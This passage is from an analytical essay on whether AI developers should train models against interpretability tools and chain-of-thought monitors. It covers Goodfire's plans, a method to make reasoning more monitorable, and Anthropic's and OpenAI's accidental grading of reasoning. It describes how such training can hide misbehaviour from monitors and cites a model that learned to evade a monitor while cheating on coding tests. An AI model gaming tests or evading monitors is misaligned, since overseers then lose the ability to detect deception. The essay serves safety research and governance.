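of all tasks, ignoring false alarms. If *m* is 10% and *r* is 80%, *f* is 8%. Now suppose that training against the tool cuts *f* to 1%. Misbehaviour may have fallen to 1.25% while the tool stayed as good as before. Or misbehaviour may still be at 10%, with the tool now catching only a tenth of it. The developer sees the same 1% either way, and needs a second tool that played no part in the training to tell which has happened.

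Goodfire suggests that developers use fast tools during training and keep slower, more thorough ones for a final test, which is practical because the test needs to run only once before release. It concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent any two of them can be. It also calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near the training of a leading model.

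### The critics and a reply

One critic on an AI safety forum objected less to the research than to the business that might follow. The critic believed that Goodfire planned to sell leading AI companies help with training on their models' internals, and that interpretability could then no longer serve as an independent test. The critic couldn't see how else investors expected to get more than $1.2 billion in future profits from the company. Another critic thought the burden of proof was reversed in practice, because AI companies will use whatever seems to solve a problem until somebody shows that it does harm.

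An interpretability researcher who had worked on such methods replied that this was a normal area of safety research and a mistake not to pursue. The researcher argued that all training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, and saw no fundamental reason to train on a model's outputs but not its internals. The researcher thought the answer depended on facts that nobody yet knew. Internals might reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. The researcher also wasn't sure that the taboo protected anything valuable, because they didn't trust any existing lie detector for models.

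The critics had a good answer to the comparison with outputs. Developers who train only on outputs can still use the reasoning and the internals as an independent check, but if they train on the internals too, they may have no such check left. The researcher replied that "internals" covers many tools and that some might keep working when others broke, which is the hope behind Goodfire's final test.

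The researcher also guessed that some uses would do more damage than others. Training on a model's internals to make it write tidier code would probably do little harm to safety tools, but training on them to stop it from gaming its tests might weaken people's ability to detect deception in general. If this is right, it is awkward for anyone who sorts research by its aim, because the use that serves capabilities is the safer of the two.

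In the reply, the researcher said that leading companies were unlikely to adopt these methods soon because their training software is so complex that changing it would be a "massive pain". When pressed, the researcher conceded that one simple version would be only fairly annoying to add, and another reader estimated that adding it would take a few days.

Steven Byrnes, who had defended keeping some safety ideas private, took a position in between. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he agreed that the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he noted that people feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into rewards or penalties. Byrnes thinks that an AI system that stored and updated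 beliefs separately from desires might do the same without making those readings unreliable. A few days later, after a reader helped him see the problem, he added a correction saying that the separation was less protective than he had claimed, though he still thought the idea deserved study.

### Studying, publishing and using

Much of this argument is hard to follow because one name covers three acts.

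The first is studying the technique. OpenAI had to train models against a monitor to learn that too much of this training does harm, so a ban on research would have prevented the experiment that is now the main basis for the taboo. An experimental model that nobody deploys also poses little danger. People who object to the research anyway seem to do so because they expect somebody to use the results, which is an objection to what happens after publication.

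Whether to publish is harder to decide. A paper can give developers a reason to leave a tool alone by showing that it breaks, or a method to use by showing that it survives. OpenAI's experiment did some of both, and a developer in a hurry could have been encouraged by its finding that light training made models more capable and better behaved. Goodfire expects to release a substantial amount of its work, which will help critics test its claims and companies copy its methods. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger, but withholding the work would suit Goodfire's business better than its critics, who would have to take the company's word that its tools still worked.

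The third act is using the technique to train a leading model. The original reason for the taboo applies most directly to this act, because millions of people may rely on the model, and the developer, outside evaluators and regulators may depend on the tool that the training has weakened.

Several later posts accept the technique under conditions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, while granting that this also rewards misbehaviour that the signs miss. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that a company that trained a model on interpretability tools should have to run its safety evaluations on the earlier version and make that version as widely available as the new one. Outsiders could then compare the two. But a company would normally use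 the technique because the earlier version behaved badly, and the condition would oblige it to release that version too.

### Training models to reason more readably

In October 2026 a method appeared that trains a model's reasoning in order to make it easier to inspect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that is informative about the answer that follows it. For a prompt *x*, the model produces *n* pairs, each with a piece of reasoning *z*ᵢ and an output *o*ᵢ. The reward for a pair is

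*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output and *p* is the probability that the model gives to it. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all *n* pieces. Suppose that there are four pieces, and that an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the output is three times as likely after its own reasoning, and the reward is log 3 divided by the output's length. If all four pieces made the output equally likely, the reward would be zero.

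The training focuses on the least informative reasoning and penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. It doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor checks for.

Anwar and colleagues first shortened the reasoning of an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. Shortening saves money but can remove steps that a monitor needs. On a set of hard science questions, their method then recovered about 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping about 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics competition problems, it recovered only about 24%. The loss on the science questions was small to begin with, as shortening had lowered the monitorability score, which a language model assigned on a scale of 0 to 4, only from 3.79 to 3.48.

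A harder test used a smaller model that had learned to get past a monitor while cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the treatment and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Despite this large improvement, the monitor still missed most of the cheating, so a developer shouldn't count on repairing a model after breaking the taboo.

Mowshowitz's rule would forbid the method because it computes a reward from the reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues asked developers to preserve monitorability, and by that standard they should want this sort of training. People who know the taboo only by its name could easily reject a technique that serves its purpose.

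### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Both companies say they follow a version of the rule. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) amended the system card of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought. In an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't train against monitors of either reasoning or internal activity, with two exceptions. First, it deliberately used filters with access to the reasoning to screen some training data taken from earlier models. Second, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same problem affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

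There had been such a lapse before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists a separate, much smaller error in Opus 4.6. It also lists Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic seems not to have been clear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought. If so, Anthropic was still forming its rule in the spring of 2025, and its talk that December of a continued practice made its record sound more consistent than it was.

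Redwood Research suggested that checking 100 random examples of the reward software's input would probably have caught the 8% error. If the examples are independent and the checker recognises the problem, the chance of finding at least one affected example is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding one.

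The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. Then in May, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed the same kind of mistake. OpenAI had a policy against grading the reasoning directly, but a new automated system found that the company had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

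Staff at Redwood Research had read a draft and pressed for more information, some of which OpenAI added. Their published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking were affected. It concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about deploying the models that the news would otherwise have caused. The rest was hard to remove because a small share of a huge training run can still be a lot of training, and OpenAI withheld the size of the run as commercially sensitive. Without that information about capabilities, outsiders couldn't fully judge the breach of a safety norm, much as METR's readers couldn't check its conclusions about Anthropic.

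Anthropic returned to the subject in a section of its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses that section under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

Neither company follows the rule in Mowshowitz's strict form, because both act on what their monitors find. Anthropic tries to limit the damage by keeping its monitors as a final test. When a monitor reveals a problem, engineers build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces it, then train the model on data that differs from both. The taboo has also affected other engineering. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic modified a new classifier, which monitors risky training tasks, to avoid encouraging the model to evade it.

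### A rule about training and a rule about publishing

By their own accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the central part of the taboo in 2026. Neither reports deliberately rewarding a leading model for how its reasoning looked to a monitor, and both treated the accidents as failures worth disclosing. The broader idea that nobody should use or study the technique has weakened. Researchers now defend studying it, a company is building a business on it, and the argument is increasingly about the conditions under which it is acceptable.

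A norm against publishing capabilities research probably would not fare as well, because the taboo on training has several advantages. A developer that keeps the taboo gets a monitor that works, whereas an author who withholds a paper mostly benefits other people. Only the few companies that train leading models can break the taboo where it matters most. An experiment that other researchers can repeat also supports the taboo, while the harm from a typical capabilities paper is still a guess.

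Even with these advantages, both companies broke the rule by accident, and some of the affected models were already public when they found out. Staff agreement wasn't enough without software or people checking that the rule was followed. A company that withholds research would need similar checks on what its employees post, present at conferences and tell their friends.

A publication norm would be easier to police in one way, because anyone can see a published paper, while the public knows about the training errors only because the companies looked for them and disclosed them. But a breach would be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a published method, while a developer that finds a training error can correct the next training run or perhaps go back to an earlier version of the model. Even going back may not undo everything, because later models often learn from the outputs of earlier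 ones.
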